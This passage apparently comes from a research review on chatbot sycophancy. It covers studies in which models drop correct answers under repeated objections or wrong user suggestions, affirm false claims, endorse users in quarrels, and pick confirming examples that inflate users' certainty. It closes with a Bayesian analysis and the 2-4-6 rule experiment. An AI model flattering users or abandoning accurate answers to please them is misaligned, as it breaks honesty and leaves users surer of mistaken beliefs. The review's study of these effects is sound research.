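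Wrong suggestions from users greatly reduced the models' accuracy, and the users' stated confidence made little difference to the size of the drop. On the forecasts, Qwen2 72B's accuracy fell by 20.2 points when users with a wrong suggestion claimed to be 80% sure, and by 17.4 points when they claimed to be only 20% sure. LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 49.1 and 47.5 points, respectively. On the reasoning and knowledge questions, the accuracy of the three models tested fell by 2.0 to 2.8 points more with high-confidence users than with hesitant ones.

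The models seem to have responded mainly to the fact that the user had named an answer. A driver who is only 20% sure that a noise comes from the wheel bearing thinks it probably comes from something else, so a model that took such numbers at face value would have reacted quite differently. Only 1.5% of the model explanations that human annotators examined mentioned the user's suggestion.

The effect on the models' uncertainty is harder to interpret. Sicilia and colleagues compared Brier scores with and without a user's suggestion, using both the models' stated confidence and their token probabilities. When simulated users were well calibrated, high-confidence suggestions improved the Brier score by 0.001 to 0.010, while low-confidence suggestions worsened it by 0.015 to 0.019. A hesitant user therefore harms the model's answer slightly less but makes the model's confidence a slightly worse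 guide to whether that answer is right. When the users' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, the changes were smaller and went in both directions.

These scores do not measure whether the models became more or less confident, and they can improve even when a model is nearly always wrong. On the forecasts, the Brier score improved by 0.04 to 0.10 when every suggestion was wrong. The researchers had refitted the conversion from raw scores to probabilities for each mix of right and wrong suggestions. A model that keeps following wrong suggestions is nearly always wrong, so its errors are easy to predict once the conversion accounts for this. A chatbot in use has no record of how often its user is right, so it has no basis for such an adjustment.

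Sicilia and colleagues also added the type of user suggestion to the conversion formula. On the forecasts with well-calibrated users, the model's confidence explained at most 2% of the variation in correctness before this change and between 1% and 5% after it, depending on the method. So the model's confidence did little to predict which forecasts were right, even when the formula took the user's stated confidence into account.

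### What happens after two models agree

Unlike the models in the assigned debates, the two models in *CRAwDAD* could accept each other's arguments. Vamosi and Forkert used 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. Their models were Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025 and designed to reason at length before answering.

One model answered and gave its confidence, and a second model looked for flaws in the reasoning. If the second model agreed, the exchange ended. Otherwise, each model could defend or change its answer, for up to four rounds in total.

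A model that agreed immediately was very confident in the answer, even if the first model had not been. A model that changed its mind usually became much more confident in its new answer than it had been in its old one. A model that defended its answer did not become less confident after being criticized.

Accuracy rose too, so at least part of the increase in confidence was justified. It rose from 84.2% to 89.4% on questions that Qwen3 answered first, and from 78.0% to 87.5% on questions that DeepSeek answered first. The debates corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence.

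How much of the rise in confidence was justified depends on how independent the two models were. Qwen3 initially answered 71.5% of the hardest questions correctly, and DeepSeek 67.9%. They disagreed on about a quarter of those questions, compared with the roughly 42% expected if their errors had been unrelated. Some questions may have misled both models, or the second may have followed the first one's reasoning. Either way, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two models working separately. Final accuracy on the hardest questions was about 80%, so any average confidence much above that was too high.

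The starting confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Neither model ever went below 60%, and both were generally as confident when wrong as when right. Vamosi and Forkert had told the first model to be confident, because otherwise the models expressed doubt and took longer. Without running the experiment without this instruction, nobody can tell how much of the later confidence it produced.

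The models that defended their answers are not comparable with the Gemma group, so their undiminished confidence does not necessarily contradict the Gemma results. A model whose confidence fell far enough would have changed its answer and no longer counted as a defender, whereas Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the first answer in every case.

Models in *CRAwDAD* also conceded more often to a more confident opponent. The more confident opponents may have made better arguments, or the models may have reacted to the confidence number itself. The second possibility matters for mutual escalation because a confident user could then sway a model without a better argument.

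### Pressure without new evidence

In many disputes with a chatbot, the user objects repeatedly without offering new evidence. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) tested four AI systems on 237 exam questions and challenged their answers in three rounds. The systems changed about a third of their answers after the first challenge.

Over the three rounds, the four systems together changed 149 right answers to wrong ones and 70 wrong answers to right ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro lost 43 right answers and gained only 10. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 also lost about twice as many as they gained, while the fourth system, Sider Fusion, gained about as many as it lost. The answers that the systems kept were more reliable. Of those that Gemini kept after the first challenge, 92% were right. When a model keeps an answer after a challenge, that can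 therefore be a sign that the answer is right, even if changing other answers makes the model less accurate overall.

A University of Arizona team led by the cardiologist Marvin Slepian studied what happens when a user repeats a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, over a long conversation. Kelley's *Study*, the university's news article, lists seven models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the models affirmed the false statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least.

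All seven models did worse on obscure topics. This may be because a model starts with less confidence when it knows little about a topic, so less pressure is needed to overturn its view, but the experiment counted affirmations and did not measure confidence.

Some models accepted the statement in one reply and rejected it in the next. This is instability rather than escalation, and a researcher who looked only at the last reply could wrongly conclude that the model had held its position or been persuaded. Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. In a related test with increasingly argumentative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 seemed the easiest to persuade, but Kelley attributes this mostly to sarcastic replies that the researchers could not interpret reliably.

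More recent tests show that the problem persists, at least in some models. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London reported on tests of 15 models. After the models answered climate questions correctly, the researchers disagreed, posed as experts or cited made-up evidence. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that all 15 models changed a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. This doesn't mean that every model changed every answer, as Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) points out. The UNESCO report names only two of the 15 models, so it is unclear how many were current.

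In 27 conversations published in December 2026, Illingworth tried the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only ChatGPT gave way, when it stopped correcting a false statement after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. There were too few conversations to rank the three products, but the results suggest that models don't always back down at the first objection.

Another 2026 audit asked models more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. Claude was the best at resisting a user's nudges. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time, according to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*. Models from the same company can also differ widely, as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did when Shapira and colleagues gave them users' suggestions.

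Counting changed answers can miss a large change in confidence. A model whose confidence drops from 95% to 55% still gives the same answer, but the next objection may be enough to change it. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) can detect such drops because it checks a model's belief at the start, sends a series of persuasive messages containing misinformation, and measures confidence along the way before a final check.

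## How a model's confidence and agreement change the user's

A model can change how sure its user is by sounding more or less confident, and by agreeing or disagreeing. When people work with an AI, their confidence tends to move closer to the AI's, and some of the change lasts after they stop using it. The effect of agreement seems to depend on how one-sided it is. Chatbots instructed to take the user's side have made people surer of their political opinions and of their own conduct in quarrels. But in an experiment with 30 kinds of decision, a chatbot that favoured each user's initial leaning still brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

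### Confidence that carries over

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, occupation and working hours. Each person answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each answer from 51% to 100%.

The AI was a simple statistical classifier, not a chatbot, and it displayed a prediction and a percentage. It was close to calibrated, with 80% of its answers correct and an average confidence of 80.4%. People answering alone were right about 64% of the time, so if they adopted the AI's average confidence for their own answers, they would be about 16 points overconfident.

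In the middle stage, people gave their own answer and confidence rating before they saw the AI's prediction for that question, so any influence on that first rating had to come from earlier questions. Even so, the gap between people's average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. Judging by how widely the gap varied between people, this was probably two or three percentage points. People's accuracy did not change.

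Half of the participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and their confidence moved less.

| | Reduction in the gap while working with the AI | Reduction still present when alone again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 SD | 0.30 SD |
| No feedback | 0.53 SD | 0.41 SD |
| Immediate feedback | 0.32 SD | 0.18 SD (not significant) |

Overall, about 70% of the shift remained once the AI was gone. Feedback probably weakened the shift because seeing how often they were wrong gave people a better guide to their own ability than the AI's percentages did. A driver who asks a chatbot about a noise in the car may wait weeks for such feedback.

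The experiment leaves some doubt about what caused the shift. Some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI did not make everyone surer. But most people began less confident than the AI, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that something other than alignment could have raised their confidence. The experiment had no comparison group, since everyone did the middle stage with the same AI. Friedemann and colleagues isolated a partner's influence better by pairing each person with both a hesitant partner and a confident one.

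It is also unclear whether people felt surer or just used higher numbers. Li and colleagues tested three arrangements: the AI advised a person who made the final decision, competed with the person under a rule that the more confident answer won, or made the decision while the person watched. People had a reason to inflate their confidence only when the more confident answer won, but the shift did not differ significantly between the arrangements. This is evidence against people deliberately matching the AI, though they may still have picked up its way of using the scale.

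### When moving towards the AI makes calibration worse

Suppose three people are each right 64% of the time, and each moves their confidence three points toward an AI's 80%. The person who goes from 72% to 75% becomes more overconfident. The person who goes from 90% to 87% becomes less overconfident, and the one who goes from 58% to 61% becomes less underconfident. Moving toward the AI's confidence can therefore improve or harm calibration.

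In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so for most people, matching the AI's confidence more closely meant worse calibration. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and 44 were underconfident. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first stage, but this relationship was no longer detectable in the later stages, so a person's average confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy.

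When the AI acted as adviser, people whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely (a higher expected calibration error) more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. They were also less likely to switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, but their final decisions were less accurate overall. These are correlations across people, so they don't show that the AI's confidence caused the bad decisions.

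After seeing the advice, people's average confidence in their final answers was 3.0 points from the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. Their final answers matched the AI's predictions 88% of the time. Since the AI was right on 80% of the questions, confidence of about 80% in an answer taken from it is reasonable, but it is a mistake to carry that confidence over to answers people reach alone.

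The AI's confidence ratings never responded to what people did, so the experiment shows influence in one direction only.

### Hedges and other signs of doubt

If people pick up confidence from an AI, signs of doubt in its answers should make them less sure. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions. Each question came with a prepared response from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and half the responses were wrong.

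One group saw only the responses. A second group also saw an uncertainty score for the whole response, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. The fourth group saw red highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability.

Uncertainty scores for the whole response or for its steps made people less confident in their own answers. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Perhaps the highlighting made the rest of the text look more reliable, but that is a guess. The three displays also differed in how the researchers estimated and showed uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain the whole difference.

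None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, so the fall in confidence helped only people who had been overconfident. People who saw scores for the reasoning steps also did fewer web searches and checked fewer links. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking, which is risky when the scores come from the same model as the answer.

Chatbots more often express doubt in words, and the phrasing can matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the response began "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. However, people can rely less on a model without becoming less sure of their own views. A driver who ignores a hesitant chatbot, for example, may still be fully convinced that she knows what is wrong with her car.

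*U-Lens* (2026) cites other studies in which hedges and statements of confidence changed users' trust, their confidence and how often they agreed with the model. The model's wording is therefore a plausible cause of escalation and a possible remedy. But users can tell from hedges which answers to doubt only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

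Agreement can make people more certain of their views even when the model gives no confidence figure. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect.

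Political attitudes often can't be checked against a correct answer, so it is hard to say how much certainty is too much. But a sycophantic chatbot supports whichever side the user is on. If people on both sides of a factual question become more certain and nobody switches, their confidence has escalated, because the share who are right hasn't changed. Accuracy may not apply to questions of value, but the user still becomes more certain based on a selection of facts that would have been different if they had held the opposite view.

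Rathje and colleagues attribute the increases in extremity and certainty to a one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversations to validation. The sycophantic chatbots also made people rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Disagreement lowered certainty in these experiments, but it may be a poor remedy in practice because people given a choice would tend to avoid disagreeable chatbots. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased.

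Two other experiments support the idea that a chatbot's disagreement can change minds, though perhaps not everyone's. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot with opposing views shifted people's opinions more than the other two kinds tested. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports on 336 people who talked to chatbots instructed to persuade them from a political standpoint. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while those with more extreme views sometimes held to them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. This last effect is still a hypothesis because it comes from a qualitative reading of the conversations.

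### Being "in the right" in a quarrel

Personal disputes are another setting where a model can be sycophantic, because it gets only one side's account. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then tested the effects of such endorsement in three experiments with 2,405 people.

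In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot over eight rounds. Participants in all three experiments then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how endorsement changed these ratings compared with disapproval.

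| Dispute | People | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or neutral reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues also report the increases in people's conviction as percentages, about 62%, 43% and 25%. The differences in points are easier to interpret, since a percentage change on a scale that starts at 1 has no natural meaning. A full point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for one short conversation.

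In the imagined disputes, the extra conviction was probably unwarranted, at least by the forum's standards. The real conflicts had no outside verdict, and some of those users may well have been in the right. The live chat therefore shows that endorsement affects conviction, but not how often the resulting conviction was mistaken.

Neither a friendly tone nor a label saying who wrote the reply detectably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, although people trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them. The replies had a stronger influence on people who considered the adviser objective.

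The main limitation is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison. They found that people often read mild approval into replies meant to be neutral. The differences in the table therefore combine any increase in conviction from endorsement with any decrease from disapproval. If most of the difference came from the disapproving chatbot making users less sure, users of the sycophantic one might end up hardly surer than people who had consulted nobody.

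### Advice that brought people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who consulted nobody. Its 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to divide savings between a bank account and shares, how much money to give a stranger, or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

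The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In its ordinary version, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The figure was 77% in a more sycophantic version, which had an added instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings. A chatbot that entrenches people would widen this gap, so the measure resembles the entrenchment test that He and colleagues used. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result for a sycophantic chatbot, 82% expected the gap to widen.

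Without a chatbot, the groups' choices were about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth. The next table compares each version of the chatbot with having no chatbot, in standard deviations.

| Effect on | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between their confidence | −0.07 | +0.12 |
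| Certainty, in tasks with a right answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, in other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Size of errors, in tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

The second row shows how sure people were that the best choice lay on one side of a set threshold, such as giving away more or less than half of the money. The certainty rows show how sure they were that they had made the best decision.

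The ordinary chatbot made people more certain, but it also made them more accurate wherever accuracy could be checked, so at least part of the extra certainty was justified. The table can't show whether all of it was, because a standard deviation of certainty and a standard deviation of error can't be compared directly.

The more sycophantic chatbot drove users' confidence apart but not their choices. Its benefit to accuracy is doubtful, since the reduction in errors fell to 0.04 and was no longer significant after adjustment for differences between tasks and between people. Certainty still rose by 0.17. This comes closer to escalation, and the final choices alone would not show it.

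The size of the narrowing depends somewhat on how choices are measured. Three of the tasks allowed only two answers, so people could hardly move further in the direction they were already leaning. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those answers with ratings of how sure people were, the ordinary chatbot's effect fell from 0.22 to 0.14 but remained clearly different from zero.

### Why the results differ

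The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the people who decided without a chatbot, they could have concluded that AI advice pushes people towards extremes, because the more sycophantic version left opposite groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary version did. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so the effect relative to no advice could be much smaller than the one they found.

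The strength of the sycophancy also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, while models made explicitly sycophantic or challenging sometimes did. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version of their chatbot, and they found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. The ordinary version is therefore the better guide to everyday use, at least for short chats. However, the comparison used only each model's first reply, and a model may become more agreeable after a user pushes back several times.

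The experiments also measured different outcomes. A person can become more convinced that shares are the better investment without putting more money into them. Rathje and colleagues measured certainty and attitudes, and Cheng and colleagues measured conviction, so neither result conflicts with a finding that choices did not become more extreme. The experiments agree more about confidence than their headline results suggest, since strongly sycophantic chatbots increased it in all of them.

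The kind of question may explain some of the rest, but the evidence is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with and without a right answer. But their estimate for moral decisions was imprecise, and was consistent with anything from a clear narrowing to a slight widening. The moral decisions were also small ones, such as sharing a few dollars with a stranger. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm when people have more at stake, as in a quarrel with a friend or a dispute over their politics.

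Users may also make allowances for a chatbot's bias. A typical set of eight considerations from the ordinary chatbot would include about five in the user's favour and three against. A user accustomed to that ratio could treat it as neutral and see encouragement only in a more lopsided reply, such as six in favour and two against. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, and by only 0.10 among the rest.

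That explanation fits poorly with the other experiments. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased, and some of Cheng and colleagues' participants called them objective even when they only echoed the user. People who don't notice a bias are unlikely to correct for it fully. Frequent users may also differ from others in ways unrelated to sycophancy, such as asking better questions.

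A simpler explanation is that the ordinary chatbot still gave people useful information. Groups came closer together when it raised more opposing considerations and stated more facts. In tasks with a right answer, they also came closer together when it mentioned a number near that answer. The length of the chat made no difference, so extra thinking time alone probably doesn't explain this.

This fits the other two experiments better. Rathje and colleagues traced the rise in certainty to one-sided facts, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Of the three aspects of sycophancy that Conlon and Schwardmann measured, flattery was the weakest predictor. A chatbot that warmly agrees with the driver but also mentions uneven tyre wear may therefore inflate her confidence less than a brusque one that lists only the signs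 of a worn bearing.

The link between a conversation's content and people's choices is only a correlation in Conlon and Schwardmann's data, because users helped steer what the chatbot discussed. The rule-discovery experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* is a more direct test because it varied the examples people received.

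## Why examples chosen to fit a belief raise certainty

Examples chosen to fit a person's guess can make that person more certain of it, whether or not the guess is right. Batista and Griffiths prove this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* for a user whose only mistake is misjudging where the examples come from. They then test the idea on 557 people trying to discover a rule about numbers.

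The examples can be true. Worn wheel bearings do hum, and the hum often gets louder with speed. A chatbot can accurately tell the driver this, but if she had asked about her tyres, it could have given her an equally good list of signs of tyre wear.

### What happens to a rational user

Each round of the analysis has three steps. First, the user brings up one hypothesis, h*, which she draws at random from her current beliefs. If she is 70% sure of the bearing, she brings it up 70% of the time. Next, the chatbot supplies a piece of data, d, of the kind that would turn up if h* were true, so each possible d has probability p(d | h*). Finally, she applies Bayes' rule as if d had come from the world:

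p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here p(h) is her earlier belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d) is how often she expects to see d, given everything she believes. The chatbot produces d exactly that often, because she drew h* from the same beliefs. Her average new belief in h, over everything the chatbot might supply, is therefore:

Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h) × Σ p(d | h) = p(h)

The p(d) terms cancel and the probabilities p(d | h) add up to 1, so across many users who start with the same beliefs, the average belief in each hypothesis does not change. The calculation does not depend on which hypothesis is true, so the truth has no influence on what users come to believe.

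Individual users' beliefs do change, because data generated from h* fit h* better, on average, than they fit any rival, so the log-odds of h* tend to rise. The surer a user becomes of h*, the more often she brings it up, and the more data generated from h* she gets. Eventually, each user is nearly certain of one hypothesis, and the share of users who settle on a given hypothesis equals the probability they gave it at the start.

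### A case with two possible causes

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from Batista and Griffiths. Suppose 70% of drivers who hear a certain hum have a worn bearing and 30% have uneven tyres. Each driver starts out 70% sure that the bearing is worn, so the drivers are well calibrated. The chatbot mentions one sign at a time. When it generates signs from a given cause, three quarters of them point to that cause.

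The first sign points to the bearing 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) and raises a driver's belief in it to 87.5%. The other 40% of the time, her belief falls to 43.75%, so she leans towards the tyres. Her average belief in the bearing is still 70%, but her average confidence in whichever cause she favours rises to 75%. She would also be right 75% of the time if the sign came from an inspection of the car, but with a sign generated from her own beliefs, she is right only 54% of the time.

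After ten signs, about 89% of drivers are more than 95% sure of one cause. In the long run, 70% become nearly certain that the bearing is at fault and 30% that the tyres are, whatever is wrong with their cars. The share who are right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%.

| | Confidence in favoured cause | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 70% |
| One sign from the car | 75% | 75% |
| One sign from the chatbot | 75% | 54% |
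| Many signs from the car | near 100% | near 100% |
| Many signs from the chatbot | near 100% | 58% |

Real people may not pick a cause to ask about at random. If each driver always asked about the cause she currently favoured, 75% of drivers would end up sure of the bearing and 60% of drivers would be right. If every driver asked only about the bearing, all of them would end up sure of it and 70% would be right. Confidence approaches 100% in every version, so the escalation doesn't depend on how drivers choose, but the result that average beliefs stay constant does depend on it.

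The original version is also hard to detect. The signs arrive exactly as often as the driver expects, so her beliefs would pass both the entrenchment test of He and colleagues and the movement test of Augenblick and Rabin. The problem can be found only by comparing her beliefs with the actual state of the cars.

A driver who knew how the chatbot picked its signs would realise that it would have given them whatever was wrong with her car, so she would ignore them and stay at 70%.

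### The 2-4-6 task

Batista and Griffiths adapted their experiment from a classic puzzle in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, heard whether each set fitted, and announced the rule once they felt highly confident.

The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students thought of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Of the 28 who announced a rule, 22 were wrong the first time, so people can convince themselves of a wrong rule without a chatbot's involvement. Those 22 had tried fewer than four sets on average, and few of these were sets that their idea ruled out. The six who were right the first time had tried eight on average, and they tested such sets more often.

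Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit of testing cases that one expects to fit the "positive test strategy", and argue that it is often sensible. Suppose a guess and the true rule each cover about the same share p of all cases. Testing a case that fits the guess is then (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose a mistake as testing a case that the guess rules out. For a fault that affects one car in ten, a positive test is nine times as likely to expose a mistake.

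Positive tests cannot expose a wrong guess when every example that fits the guess also fits the true rule, as was the case for most of Wason's students. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and tries 8-10-12 will be told that it fits, and the same will happen with any other set that goes up by two.

The hidden rule in Batista and Griffiths's version was "three even numbers", which Klayman and Ha also discuss. With this rule, a person who guesses "going up by two" can find the mistake with a positive test, because 1-3-5 fits the guess but breaks the rule. But in Batista and Griffiths's version, the AI supplied the sequences, all of which fitted the rule. A person who saw only sequences that also fitted their guess would never see 1-3-5 fail.

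### The experiment

Participants spent three rounds with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and rated how likely their guess about the rule was to be right. Four of the experiment's five conditions bear most directly on the theory. In the first, the agent used the default model, with no instruction to be agreeable or critical. In the second, it gave participants sequences that confirmed their guess, and in the third, sequences that went against it. In the fourth, participants got random sequences of even numbers, regardless of their guess.

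| Sequences people received | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|
| Chosen to confirm the guess | +9.5 points |
| From the default model | +5.4 points |
| Chosen to go against the guess | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | −56.8 points |

Only 5.9% of people who used the default model found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random sequences. Escalation was clearest in the confirming condition, where confidence rose by an unjustified 10.5 points among people who never found the rule.

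Confidence rose only slightly with the default model. Most of the 62-point gap between the default model and random sequences comes from how far confidence fell among people who saw random sequences. The default model did harm mainly by keeping people from losing confidence in wrong guesses.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default model behaved much like one told to confirm people's guesses. The 4.1-point difference in confidence between the two conditions was not significant, but their equivalence test allowed for a gap of up to 11.3 points, about twice the default model's entire effect. The equivalence test for discovery allowed for a difference of up to 8.2 percentage points, which is more than the default model's 5.9% discovery rate. The results are consistent with the two models behaving alike, but they don't establish how similar the models were.

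Sequences that went against people's guesses lowered confidence, but they did not help significantly more people find the rule than confirming sequences did. Under the theory, this is plausibly because both kinds of sequence depended on the person's guess, and only the random ones were a fair sample of the sequences that fit the rule. A sequence like 2-4-8 shows that "going up by two" is wrong but still fits "increasing even numbers", whereas 48-6-22 rules out both. Since most people were wrong, those who lost confidence still ended up better calibrated.

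People also dropped out at different rates in different conditions. If the random sequences drove away people who were struggling, those who remained would look better at the task than the whole group was. But dropout alone could explain the difference in discovery rates only if four fifths of that group had left and none of those who left would have found the rule. The default model's 5.4-point rise is more fragile. It is based on 105 people, and another dozen who had each lost 50 points would have cancelled it.

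The task was also abstract, with little at stake. Batista and Griffiths note that deeply held political or social beliefs may be harder to shift, but that models may be more reluctant to contradict people about them. Three rounds are too few to show whether anyone would have reached near certainty, which is one reason to simulate such users over longer conversations. The experiment measured how the choice of examples affected people's confidence. Mutual escalation would also require their growing confidence to affect the next examples, which the experiment did not measure.

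### Whether people allow for the selection

The theory assumes that users take the examples for a fair sample of the world. If they did so fully, their confidence should have risen much more than it did. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100 and can repeat. Then 125,000 sequences consist of three even numbers, but only 48 of those go up by two. Someone who thought the AI picked its sequences at random from those that fit the true rule should count 8-10-12 as evidence of about 2,600 to 1 for "even numbers going up by two" over "even numbers", so that one example should have made them almost certain.

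Confidence rose by an average of less than ten points over three rounds. Some people may have started with confidence too high to rise much further, and others probably didn't treat the sequences as random draws.

In other settings, people do take account of how examples were chosen. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, people drew narrower conclusions from similar examples when they believed someone had picked them from within the category than when the examples seemed to have come up by chance. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which people learned a new word from the same examples, but generalised differently depending on whether the person who chose them knew what the word meant. A user who sees the chatbot as a knowledgeable teacher may therefore be misled more than one who thinks it is choosing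 examples to fit her guess.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people correct for a source that favours their first guess. Participants estimated the average of six numbers drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, but not all on the other side. Participants knew how this worked and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

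In one task, people saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so a careful participant would count each as 70 and estimate the average of all six as 110. The median answer was 110 in a comparison group that also saw stand-ins for the hidden numbers, and 120 among people who saw only the selected numbers.

Participants were split around that median. Six in ten were best described as either correcting fully for the selection or ignoring it completely. Practice with feedback didn't help, but a reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half, which suggests that many people could make the correction but hadn't thought of it. Chatbot users have less information than Enke's participants, since nobody tells them how the chatbot picks its examples.

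Batista and Griffiths's rational user does not adjust for how the examples were selected, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn to discount a chatbot's bias. Enke's results suggest that some real users make this adjustment and others do not, so the average effect could be small even if some people are badly misled.

The amount of other information people see also affects how certain they become. The number sequences that confirmed a guess contained nothing to correct it, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot also raised opposing points.

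Agreement that comes without examples may have little effect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people estimated how likely it was that someone in an image was over 21, then saw an AI's verdict. Those who already put the chance above roughly 62% hardly changed their estimates, on average, when the AI answered "over 21". Verdicts that contradicted people's beliefs changed their estimates more. A simple Bayesian account would instead predict that a second opinion that agrees raises confidence at least a little. Unlike an example, which looks like new evidence, a bare verdict gives people nothing new to think about.

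### Where one-sided examples come from

Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons why an ordinary model might pick examples that confirm a guess. It may treat a request for help as a request for verification, or training may have taught it to agree because people rate agreement more highly. A model trained to write likely continuations may also favour text consistent with what the user has just said.

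Models show a similar habit when there is no user to please. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 models play a version of the 2-4-6 task, with up to 45 tests each. The models mostly proposed sequences that fitted their current guess. In its extended reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B tried about one sequence that did not fit its guess for every seven that did.

Instructions to consider opposites or to track two complementary rules raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the models that reasoned at length. The best of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the rule 73% of the time without these instructions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and testing one's own guess differs from choosing examples for someone else. Still, the results make it plausible that models sometimes choose confirming examples for reasons other than flattery.

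A user can also get examples that fit a belief by asking a slanted question. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked people to write search terms on topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime. The terms leaned towards what people already believed, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.34. When people looked up a food or drink of their choice, only 8% said they had wanted to confirm a belief.

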